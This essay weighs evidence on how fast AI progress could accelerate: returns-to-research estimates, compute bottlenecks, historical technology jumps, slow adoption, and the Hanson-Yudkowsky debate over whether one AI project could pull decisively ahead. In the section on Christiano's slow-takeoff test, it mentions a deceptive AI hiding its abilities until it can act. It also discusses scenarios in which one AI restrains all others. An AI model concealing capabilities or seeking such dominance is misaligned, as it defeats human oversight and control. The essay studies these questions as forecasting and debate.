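Ord concludes that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the curve. Suppose a laboratory finds that a measure of AI capability, A, grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the standard equation this looks like the approach to a singularity, but if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points every month, A eventually overtakes every exponential and is still finite on every date. A slow stretch now can also be followed by a much faster one later, so whether the integral or the sum of round lengths is finite depends on the entire future course of the process.

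He still thinks that if a 1% rise in A speeds up progress by more than 1%, that is some evidence for an explosion, and that quickly falling generation times would be further evidence. But very small differences near the threshold separate an explosion from a slowdown, and the available measures of intelligence are rough.

The choice of measure can also mislead. The research organisation METR rates AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system that never failed at tasks of this kind would have an infinite time horizon, but on another scale its success rate would just have reached 100%. It might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas.

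### Estimates of the returns to research

Empirical work mostly concerns the simpler question of whether λ is larger than β. Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research. Confusingly, several papers also call this ratio r. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2. Growth accelerates when the exponent is above 1, which happens exactly when the ratio is also above 1. The returns are 1 if doubling the research input doubles the efficiency of software, and 2 if doubling the input quadruples efficiency (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025).

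During a period of steady growth, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, comparing how fast efficiency doubled in particular domains with how fast inputs grew. Davidson and Thomas Houlden built on that work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), which also models the initial jump in speed after AI takes over the research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied computer chess. Tadepalli (2026) presents these figures alongside his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

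| Estimate | Basis | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

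Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. The estimates are also less independent than they look, because Eth and Davidson's report and the later paper by Davidson and Houlden both draw heavily on one earlier set of estimates. Ho and Whitfill say that the whole literature has relied on flawed data and models, which is why they want experiments. A reader commenting on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* is harsher, complaining that half the inputs to one key estimate are guesses by five laboratory employees and worrying that the formal presentation will make them look like evidence. That is a fair warning about the width of the ranges, though forecasters who refuse to guess at these numbers usually end up assuming values for them without saying so.

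### Better workers and more workers

The standard model also assumes that enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform.

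A self-sustaining explosion requires AI to improve fast enough in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how fast humans do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency and finds that the computing power needed for a given result falls about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

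Capability is harder to measure because no public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days after 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He also estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, based on the lengths of 96 tasks that METR timed with human professionals. The resulting returns are 3.45, assuming that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's test. If research contains more projects that take months or years, the human share will shrink more slowly.

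Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both kinds of returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from scattered and noisy studies. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Better knowledge of the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

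In his model, any self-sustaining acceleration also leads to infinity at a finite date, because the model uses a continuous equation with no generation time. This result therefore doesn't count against Ord. We can use the model's returns to judge whether growth would speed up, but not whether it would ever become vertical.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

A laboratory uses computing power to run AI researchers, run experiments and train its final models. The derivation of r = 1 + λ − β and Tadepalli's model include only the first of these uses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% went into experiments. A million AI researchers with excellent ideas might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips on which to test them.

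How much this matters depends on whether researchers can substitute for experiments, for example by thinking harder about which ones to run. The same issue arises for human labour in Tadepalli's model. If AI can do 90% of research tasks in unlimited quantity, the remaining 10% limit the gain to tenfold when tasks cannot substitute for one another, and to about 370-fold with the moderate substitution that Tadepalli assumes.

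The best-known attempt to answer this for experiments is a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. They looked at how laboratories combined researchers and computing power as the relative price of the two changed. If a laboratory can easily replace one with the other, it should shift its spending towards whichever becomes cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. This uncertainty is serious because a lack of substitution could stop an explosion even if the returns to research are well above 1.

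Final training runs may be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that better algorithms have helped much more at large scale than at small scale, with pretraining gains of about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If this is true of algorithms in general, progress will slow once laboratories stop adding chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more chips every year, and with a fixed supply they might look for different ones.

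The number of chips can also grow. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. A software loop that is too weak to sustain itself might still accelerate with these extra chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower, and in Ord's terms they have long generation times.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure the present strength of the loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. They ask how much a one-point gain on the index would have to raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Their calculation multiplies three quantities:

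1. The returns to research, which they put at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
2. The effect of better algorithms on capability, which they put at 6.5.
3. The effect of capability on research effort, which nobody has measured directly.

The product has to be above 1, so the third quantity has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

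Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 16-point gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Around the time of the first model, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated their speed-up at about fourfold, or roughly 9% per point over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a speed-up of around tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating under its own power at present.

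They consider the fourfold figure too high, which makes the conclusion safer, but the threshold might also be too high. One of the estimates they list, from 2026, is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the reported 9% would exceed it. If the true speed-up was only twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the gain was about 4% per point, below both thresholds.

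The average also doesn't show changes within the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point is rising, and Anthropic's own figures also suggest this. The lines of code each of its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 did better than human researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. None of these figures measures the speed of research. Lines of code are a particularly weak substitute, since AI makes it easy to write more of them.

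Anthropic's 26% figure for automated research comes from a better-designed study. Its researchers sorted the company's work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. But as Tadepalli notes, the company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or see whether the remaining tasks are bottlenecks.

Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stop. AI is probably best at improving things that are easy to test, such as the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If that code already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", which end when the parts that AI cannot improve become the bottleneck. In a year's data, a spurt could look just like the start of an explosion, which is an example of Ord's warning.

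Cunningham and colleagues appear to disagree with Tadepalli because they estimate different things. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the help AI gives today is enough to sustain acceleration, while Tadepalli asks whether the loop would sustain itself in the long run, as AI takes over almost all of the research. The present evidence fits a loop that is too weak now but strong enough later about as well as it fits one that never becomes strong enough.

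Laboratories could reduce the uncertainty with little effort. They could publish how much computing power they spend on running AI systems as researchers, since Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this. They could ask their managers how much faster research would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. Ord also wants them to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

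## Whether past and present technology changes in jumps or by degrees

Nobody can yet tell from measurements of AI research whether the self-improvement loop will sustain itself, so many forecasters look at how other technologies developed. Gradualists draw roughly this argument from the record:

1. Technical capability usually improves continuously, without large jumps.
2. People take years or decades to put an invention to wide use.
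3. Institutions such as firms, courts and regulators set the pace of that use.
4. So AI will probably transform the world by degrees.

Premises 2 and 3 could support the conclusion even if premise 1 were false, because a sudden invention can still spread slowly. Premise 1 alone would not be enough, because a continuous rise can be very fast.

### Growth over the very long run

The economist Michael Kremer also proposed an explanation for the long acceleration in growth that he found. Each person has some small chance of inventing something useful, and everybody can copy an invention once it exists. More people therefore produce more inventions, and for most of history better ways of getting food allowed populations to grow. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the largest population,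 had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

In Kremer's account, growth accelerates smoothly. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) instead divides two million years of estimated world output into a few long periods of steady exponential growth, called growth modes. It also includes the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

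| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode is about 140 to 250 times faster than the one before. If the next mode speeds up by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's example, whose dates are only illustrative, such a mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. His preferred model gave estimates for the next change ranging from 1976 to 2120. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he later described a change that would come within a century or so, take about five years, and lead to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

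Hanson's history gives gradualists only limited support. He finds very long periods of steady growth, but also rare changes in its pace. If the next change were as large as the last, it would overwhelm most institutions.

Recent decades fit Hanson's model badly. Under it, growth should still be speeding up towards a doubling of world output every 6.3 years, with 2020 as the midpoint of the change. But *Hyperbolic growth* reports that the doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still. Smooth acceleration fits no better, since the accelerating curve that best fits Hanson's data reaches infinity in 2004. According to an analysis from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, but this one may be different.

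The ancient figures are also poor. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller of long-run growth remarks that if curve-fitters can attribute every mismatch to error, any curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline. The record shows that growth can become a hundred times faster, but we probably can't tell from it whether that happened in steps or along a curve.

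### Jumps in individual technologies

World output combines the effects of thousands of inventions, so it could rise smoothly even if each invention arrived suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept extending until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

The researchers measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 makes 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was so clear that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

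They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental missile
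- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. This is an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends where they suspected jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds big jumps in 12 of the 50 technologies on its list. Its author guesses that closer study would confirm four of them as large and robust, and suspects that even four is too many.

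For a forecast about AI, the yearly rate of jumps matters more. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) estimates it at about 0.1% per year for each trend, or 1% per decade. That average includes long stretches of ancient history when very little happened, so it may be too low for a fast-moving field. Grace also calculates that large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in the trends, and she came to think that jumps were more common than she had assumed.

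Jumps were most common in features that were not the main point of the product. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Engineers could perhaps have built such things earlier if anyone had wanted them. AI Impacts found no large jump in any of the six trends that closely tracked what a product was for. Chess programs, for example, never got ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018.

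This pattern helps Christiano in his argument with Yudkowsky over human evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* relates Yudkowsky's point that the steps from monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, yet only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so large and easy gains could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, he argues, want useful systems and will take easy gains as soon as they see them. The reply has merit, but a company can only pursue gains it knows how to look for.

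Nuclear weapons are a much harder case for gradualists, because explosive power was exactly what the builders wanted. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump of some 7,000 years. They relied on newly discovered physics, a huge budget and a chain reaction that does not start below a critical mass. (The cost of a given amount of explosive power does not seem to have fallen much, if at all.)

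A threshold can also turn steady progress into a jump. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When two British airmen made the crossing in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in one day after sixteen years of steady improvement in aeroplanes. Someone tracking the range of aeroplanes could have predicted this. AI might progress similarly in jobs that require several abilities at once, if it can't do the job until the last of those abilities is good enough.

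Grace also noticed that sharp changes of pace tend to coincide with jumps, though she says this pattern needs checking. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in fourteen of these a change of pace coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress to follow.

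So premise 1 is true of most technologies most of the time, but the uncommon exceptions include one of the most consequential inventions of the twentieth century.

### A slow takeoff, year by year

Christiano expects a slow AI takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

AI Impacts applied the same ratio to the past, looking for any doubling of world output that was not preceded by another that took at most four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow by this measure, so a fast takeoff would have no precedent in the last five thousand years.

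But a takeoff can pass the test and still be extremely quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives the example of AI that can do any work people do and whose output triples every year. The table below shows this example, assuming that human output grows by 3% a year and that both outputs are 100 in year 0.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
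| −4 | 1 | 90 | – |
| −3 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the four years before year 0 and then doubles again in one year, so this is a slow takeoff. AI grows from about 1% of the economy to three-quarters of it in five years. A parliament that opened a two-year inquiry when growth reached 11% would receive the report just as the one-year doubling began.

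In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, one researcher calculates that ten years of growth at even a milder 20% a year would equal about ninety years at the twentieth century's rate of 2%. He gives such explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance, while his opponent gives it 65%.

Yudkowsky argues that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. Regulators may keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars work, so output would barely move while the underlying AI kept improving. A deceptive AI might also hide its abilities until it could act on them. In either case, the most dangerous systems could arrive before output had doubled in four years or in one, so Christiano's test would give no warning.

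### The same progress on two scales

Direct measures of AI capability avoid the problem of regulation, but they can give opposite impressions of how smooth progress is. Progress looks fast but steady on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace was about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

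ARC-AGI-3, a single test from the same period, shows a completely different pattern. It puts an AI system into small, unfamiliar games and leaves it to work out the rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people can solve all of the games, while the best AI system scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

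Most of the apparent jump disappears if we treat the scores as success rates and convert them to odds. The odds of success were about 1 to 200 in March, 0.43 to 1 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They rose about 86-fold in the roughly four months to late July and about fourfold in the next six weeks, so they multiplied by roughly 2.5 to 3 each month in both periods. Three results cannot establish a trend, and companies may have started training for this kind of game once the test existed. But the example shows how a steady rise in ability can barely change a test's scores for a long time and then raise them sharply, as the ability passes through the range of difficulty that the test covers.

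The software around a model also affects its score. On the same day, the same GPT-6 Astra model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory.

Yudkowsky can accept that AI capability grows smoothly and still expect a sudden effect on society. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Historians might later plot all of this progress as a straight line. Premise 1 therefore needs to specify a measure. The measures that matter most, such as whether AI can replace a whole team of researchers, may be closer to the single test than to the index.

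### From invention to use

Gradualists often cite the slow spread of electric power, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and the big gains in productivity came in the following decade.

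The old factories were designed around a steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. Owners who simply replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let engineers arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. That required new factories and people who knew how to run them, so many owners sensibly waited until their old equipment wore out.

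The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something similar in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations as separate stages. Methods can advance quickly while the other two stages take decades. A hospital has to know that a system is safe before relying on it, and the makers of self-driving cars could improve reliability only by driving on real roads, where mistakes can do serious harm. Exam results are weak evidence of how useful AI is at work, since a lawyer's daily work differs from the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

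They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) similarly compare AI models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which changed society profoundly. People developed institutions to temper the effects, such as libel laws and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for banks. Farrell and colleagues stress that these institutions took long, deliberate effort and needed constant revision. This usefully corrects premise 3, because institutions may slow a technology down without directing it toward good ends, and the useful ones may come late.

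Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that people in medicine, law and other fields have taken up chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. AI also needs fewer new buildings than electricity did, because most offices already have computers and an internet connection.

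A more ambitious reply is that AI could do the work of adoption. Much of the delay with electricity came from a shortage of people who could redesign a factory. A capable AI system could study how a firm works, write the software to connect its old systems, and train the staff. If established firms still refused to change, new ones built around AI could take their customers.

The reply is convincing for tasks such as rewriting software, where AI can do the work and quickly check the result. It is weaker where the delay comes from a lack of trust, a legal duty or a physical process. A more capable system cannot grant itself a medical licence or instantly acquire ten years of safety records. It might produce better evidence for a regulator, but the regulator would still have to read it and decide.

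So far AI's spread among firms looks fairly quick but undramatic. In a Census Bureau survey of US firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, half of all firms would use it in a little under five years. Electric motors took about two decades to go from under 5% of factory power to half, but this comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm can count as a user even if AI does very little of its work.

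These figures also do not cover the case that matters most for an abrupt change. An AI laboratory both invents its systems and uses them first, so if AI speeds up AI research, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms will not hold that research back. Premises 2 and 3 are good reasons to expect the wider economy to change more slowly than the technology, but much weaker reasons to expect the technology itself to advance slowly.

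### A break caused by expectation

Institutions can change suddenly, although gradualists usually treat them as something that slows change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of a technological threshold could cause an abrupt social break before anyone reaches that threshold. He is criticising accounts of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over more work. He thinks these accounts leave out conflict and treat the public as onlookers.

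Jedlička starts from the sociological idea that people act on their interpretation of a situation, whether or not it is accurate. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. In the same way, people who expect machines to take their jobs or their freedom may organise against AI, while others whose income depends on AI organise to defend it. Jedlička calls the result a social singularity if these anticipatory responses become powerful enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI, but he does not count ordinary protest or regulatory delay.

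Fear of a singularity might lead governments to stop the research, which would make the prediction self-defeating, or to race ahead with it. Jedlička also expects countries to react differently. He suggests that the European Union's stronger social protections might help it absorb job losses with less conflict, and that the Chinese state could control both the technology and the public debate about it.

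Most of his historical examples show only that technological change can provoke a revolt, not that expectation alone can. The Luddites of 1811–12 and the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s were reacting to machines that employers had already installed. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 is a better example, because the writers demanded limits on AI before it could do most of their work. But the strike changed the rules of one industry and did not redirect AI development.

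The bank run is also an imperfect model. Each depositor has a strong reason to withdraw money before the others and can do so in an afternoon, but a person who fears AI has no comparable way to opt out of it. Governments and investors are more like depositors, since they control large sums and worry about acting too late.

Jedlička accepts that nobody can predict when a social singularity would happen, because revolutions and coups often surprise even the people who take part in them. That makes the idea hard to test. Unless someone specifies in advance how large a change in policy or investment would count as a social singularity, almost any political upheaval over AI could be called one afterwards.

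## Whether acceleration stays inside one project

Acceleration is local if it stays inside one project, and shared if other projects soon get most of the gains too, by copying them, buying them or finding them independently. Either kind can be fast or slow, though people tend to picture local acceleration as the fast kind. A laboratory with a modest secret might pull ahead of its rivals by a few per cent a year, while a thousand firms that trade improvements freely might all double their research output every month.

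Faster progress makes the same lag a bigger disadvantage. If research output doubles every year, a firm three months behind the leader has about 84% of the leader's output. If it doubles every month, that firm has only 12.5%. So the gap between first and second place could become very large even if ideas keep leaking as fast as they do now.

### The company that improves its own tools

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about local acceleration on their shared blog for several weeks in late 2008, and again on stage in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts with a transcript of the stage debate. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local rise to superintelligence.) They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact, but disagreed about whether a single AI written by programmers would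 go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and Yudkowsky above 10%.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them in private. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

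The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have understood a new technology so far ahead of everyone else, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved it, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

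Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because better software helped the engineers but did not redesign their brains. He argued that the same was true throughout human history. Writing, science and computers each led to other inventions, while the human brain stayed almost the same. He thought an AI that understood its own design could improve its own intelligence as well as its inventions.

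### A change in design or a mass of detail

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the step from chimpanzee to human. Most of the brain's structure looks the same in both, and the human version did not take a thousand times as much natural selection to produce. He inferred that a fairly small change in the design of a mind can have huge effects. An AI could also grow much faster than a brain. Hominid brains took about five million years to become five times larger, while a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

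If a few insights into how minds work matter this much, one team could find them first. Yudkowsky guessed on stage in 2011 that about ten more insights were needed.

Hanson attributed human success to culture. Language, free hands and a wide range let early humans pass on what they learned. Culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it to keep accumulating, but a species that crosses this threshold could pull far ahead without much change in its brain. Hanson thought that a group of people with somewhat better brains, left in a forest without civilisation, would still lose to ordinary people who had it. A clever AI that started with little knowledge would be in a similar position.

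Yudkowsky also thought Hanson had derived his growth modes from the wrong kind of graph. He argued that a useful graph would plot a process's output against the thinking that goes into it, because a graph of output over time leaves out the effect of the thinking itself getting faster and better. Hanson answered that if changes to the inventing mind matter most, the arrival of humans should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but in his figures the three speedups are similar in size.

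Both explanations of human success are hard to test because it happened only once. Hanson noted that chimpanzees gained nothing from humans developing culture first, because they could not copy it, whereas latecomers to farming and industry still gained a great deal. Even on Hanson's account, then, one party can take over when the others cannot copy its advances, so it matters whether rival AI projects could copy the leader's.

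Hanson added many smaller arguments over the years. Muehlhauser quotes a list of fifteen from Hanson's 2016 book, including that high-level design had made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Hanson also compared the local scenario to the plot of a supervillain comic. The comparison is unfair, because the scenario depends more on feedback than on genius, but it does capture how much has to happen before anybody else notices. One reader complained that the sources behind the list are much weaker than Hanson's confident wording suggests. Muehlhauser agreed, though he had called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea.

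### Whether improvements travel

Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most doesn't get further and further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, since China could easily import what others had already worked out. By contrast, hominids left chimpanzees behind because no useful genes crossed between them.

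In 2008 Yudkowsky expected AIs to differ too much to share improvements easily. The AI projects of the time had almost nothing in common, and programmers could not buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new system. Even two copies of the same program, after each saw an apple for the first time, might store the concept in forms the other could not read. He expected an AI to find it much easier to change its own code than to sell the change to an AI built differently, so its improvements, and the further gains built on them, would stay within its own project.

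Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in a confusing variety of forms and then converge. Early car makers tried steam, for instance. Visionaries build incompatible systems because they enjoy starting from scratch, but commercial developers have good reasons to adopt common standards. Once they do, a lone developer who starts from scratch rarely beats a community that shares its improvements.

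He also thought that futurists underrate how much people depend on one another. They imagine space colonies, factories and AI projects that supply all their own needs, like a small tribe, although the modern world got rich through specialisation and trade. Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer has its own processors and doesn't send difficult calculations to distant specialists. That was fair in 2008, but people now send such calculations to distant data centres whenever they use a large AI model.

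Yudkowsky accepted that dependence on suppliers holds a leader back. Someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not have used it to take over the world, because nobody had the factories to make more. He worried about technology that removes this limit. Suppose computers run copies of human minds at ten thousand times normal speed, and one state finds a way to make them 50% faster. If it keeps the secret for fifty minutes, its researchers get almost a year of working time to find the next improvement.

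Such an advantage compounds more when more of a project's progress comes from its own work. If a project's researchers become 50% more productive but 90% of its progress comes from outside, it advances only 5% faster. If all its progress comes from inside, it advances 50% faster and can reinvest the whole gain. Hanson and Yudkowsky both saw that the share of progress from inside the project mattered, and much of their disagreement is about how large it would be.

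The 2013 paper sets out two extremes. What it calls a "global" takeoff is shared acceleration.

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to trade improvements | Similar enough to trade freely |
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Discoveries | Mostly secret | Published or sold |
| What improves an AI | Its own changes to itself | The work of the whole industry |
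| Late breakthroughs | Turn a lead of days into a gulf | Arrive gradually in many places |
| Result | One AI can restrain all the others | Much trade and no global coordination |

The rows can vary independently. For example, an industry could have very similar designs and very few projects, which is roughly the current situation.

Yudkowsky leans towards the local extreme, mostly because he expects very high returns when an AI uses its abilities to improve itself. In an example that even he finds implausible, a simple trick leads to superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. No rival would be likely to find the trick in the same five seconds, and the other rows of the table would hardly matter. The logic is sound, but it makes his view on locality depend on his view on speed. Someone who expects the process to take two years has much less reason to expect it to stay local. When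 Hanson suggested that the world might notice such a project after a year and destroy it, Yudkowsky replied only that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

He did give weight to evidence from chess. Chess programmers who published their code had improved one another's work and sped up progress. Together with Hanson's argument about standards, this made a shared explosion seem to him "not completely unthinkable".

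Acceleration shared among many projects might still leave humans out. Yudkowsky compares biological humans to a country whose laws keep out all foreign investment, because an AI can't install a better algorithm in a human brain. Even with a thousand AI projects trading with one another, humans would benefit only if they owned the AIs or if some of the AIs cared about them. Hanson relied more on law, and expected insurance, property rights and shareholdings in rival projects to limit both the harm and the inequality.

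### How the predictions have fared

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Almost all leading language models use the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google published in 2017, and engineers also use it for images and speech. A better transformer would help nearly everyone in the industry. Yudkowsky was clearly wrong to expect that incompatible designs would keep such improvements inside the project that made them.

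Companies can share methods more easily than what their models have learned. Engineers can attach a trained language model to one that handles images. They can also sometimes merge two models by averaging their internal numbers, but generally only if both were developed from the same original model. Companies cannot simply combine what their separately trained models have learned. They mostly train each new generation from scratch on similar collections of text, much as Yudkowsky expected when he said that sharing data would be easier than sharing what a system had learned from it. However, a company can train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a possibility neither man discussed much.

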